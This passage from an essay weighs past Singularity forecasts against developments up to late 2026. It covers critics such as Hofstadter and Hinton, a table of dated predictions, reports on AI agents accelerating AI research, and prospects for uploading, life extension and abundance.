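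Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think such disputes have less to do with technology than the participants believe. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it only likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead, while weak ones are willing to try but disagree about the rate of growth or the right model. Fisher and Severini then reduce the future to whether innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, the problems that have to be solved before progress can continue. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady, and if innovations multiply faster, the result is something like a Singularity.

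In their view, the strong transformationalist has to be sure that intelligence doesn't have to be biological, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They describe this as closer to faith than to science. The criticism fits Kurzweil, who extended his law back to the Big Bang, but not Good or Chalmers, whose arguments depend only on a machine being able to improve machines.

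Fisher and Severini also hold that their basic questions are "not liable to scientific proof". For the first question, that was already doubtful in January 2025, and later events have made it more so. They quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that a model trained on what humans do will not do better than humans. But in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, so there was no human proof to copy. Fisher and Severini also warned that AI trained on its own output might get steadily worse. This can happen in experiments, but the systems people use have kept improving.

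### Critics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for a book on minds and machines, had been one of the best-informed doubters. In 2008 he told *IEEE Spectrum* that a Singularity might happen someday, but probably not "in the next couple of centuries", because life and intelligence were far more complex than Singularitarians thought.

By the summer of 2023, Hofstadter had changed his mind. He told an interviewer that he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but that this had seemed too far off to worry about. The new language programs had made some of his deepest beliefs collapse. He now thought AI might soon surpass people and become as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches, which depressed him every day.

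Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's systems, moved in the same direction. He left Google in May 2023 to speak about the risks, and said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Neither man had a reason to want the new conclusion. Both changed their minds after seeing what the programs could do, as forecasters should when they get new evidence. But their change of mind adds no independent evidence, because everyone else can examine the programs too.

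Others remained sceptical or became so. Chislenko said in Hanson's 1998 discussion that he no longer believed in a single point at which progress would speed up without limit. Horgan still rejects the Singularity, though ChatGPT surprised him. Brooks still expects gradual change and has made that view easier to check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he sorted his 2018 predictions into things that would happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not before 2050, when he will be 95. He then began publishing regular scores.

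### The dated forecasts

Most people on either side were less careful than Brooks, but some gave dates. The earliest was the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2007 Ben Goertzel thought a coordinated effort could produce a Singularity by about 2016. Kurzweil, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), expects AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He says that by 2045 people will have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold.

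The physicist Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil's exponential curves were the early parts of S-curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected growth to stop when about 72% of people were online.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Near-vertical progress by 2025 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2001 | Wrong |
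| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware for roughly human performance by 2010 | Right on his own estimate of the brain, which others dispute |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Late, at best |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2008 | Singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe | Open |
| Koch, 1998 | Neural correlates of consciousness by 2023 | Wrong |
| Modis, 2005 | Internet use levels off at about 72% | Wrong: about 92% in the United States |
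| Goertzel, 2007 | Singularity possible by about 2016 | Did not happen, though he made it depend on a coordinated effort |
| Hofstadter, 2008 | Probably no Singularity for a couple of centuries | Open, but he has abandoned it |
| Brooks, 2008 | No human-level AI before 2030 | Open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | People still wondering in 2100 whether it is near | Open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029, merger with machines by 2045 | Open |

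The enthusiasts look worse in this table partly because their forecasts came due first. A prediction that something will happen by 2016 can be proved wrong in 2016, long before anyone can confirm a prediction that it won't happen for two centuries. The sceptics' long forecasts have still lost credibility, because machines now do things that most sceptics expected to be very hard. If asked in 2008, Hofstadter would surely have given a tiny probability to AI helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis within twenty years.

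Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much more reasonable than it did when he first made it. He also has a related $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by then. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took one model for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on interviews lasting hours, which are a much harder test.

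Mathematics is also far from "everything". A proof has a clear standard of success and a computer can often check it, so an AI can try enormous numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work. Success is harder to check in work such as running a school or repairing a roof. The Riemann proof shows that AI can contribute to discoveries at the highest level of a demanding science. It refutes the claim that machines could only repeat what people had already done, but it does not show whether one system can soon do every kind of work.

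### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines. The most detailed figures so far come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

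These numbers don't measure the speed of research as a whole. Suppose, generously, that the agents removed 46% of all the hours a project takes. The project would then go about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). Faster agents couldn't improve on that unless they also took over some of the remaining hours. The real gain is presumably smaller, because people choose which tasks to hand over, have to check the results, and often wait for computing time.

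Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

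The following month, however, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. AI could be contributing a good deal while harder problems absorb the benefit, leaving the overall trend unchanged, as Hanson described with engineers and Moore's law. But the October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview.

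The first part of Good's argument is therefore coming true, as AI does real work on AI, but the runaway improvement he expected has not appeared. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a much better test of Hanson's objection than anything available in 1998. If such a system did most of the research and progress still followed the existing trend, the case for an intelligence explosion would be considerably weaker.

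### Uploading, ageing and abundance

Nobody has uploaded a person, and progress in machine intelligence has brought uploading only a little closer. The main reason to doubt forecasts of uploading is the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with hopes of simulating a whole human brain. People now largely regard the project as a failure, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

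Mapping brains has gone better than simulating them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps all the connections in the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an upload would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Horgan's doubt therefore still holds, and the 2045 date for merging with machines has much less support than the 2029 date for human-level AI.

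The movement's hopes for much longer lives have fared no better. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the places where people live longest. It concluded that large increases this century are implausible unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

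Kurzweil hopes and expects that medicine will reach the point where each year of research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy, so that death from old age keeps receding. In the best periods of the past, life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about three months per year. Gains would have to come at least four times as fast, and most past gains came from saving the young, which can't be repeated. AI may help to find drugs, but testing whether a drug lengthens human life takes many years, however well the trial is designed.

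The promise of abundance is the easiest to compare with ordinary statistics. Software, text and pictures have become very cheap, and AI has made them cheaper, but food has not become similarly cheap. The United Nations estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, in a world that already grows enough to feed everyone, so a lack of intelligence is hardly the main obstacle. Advanced AI is also still scarce. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of it a day at list prices in the autumn of 2026, more than many people in poor countries earn in a year.
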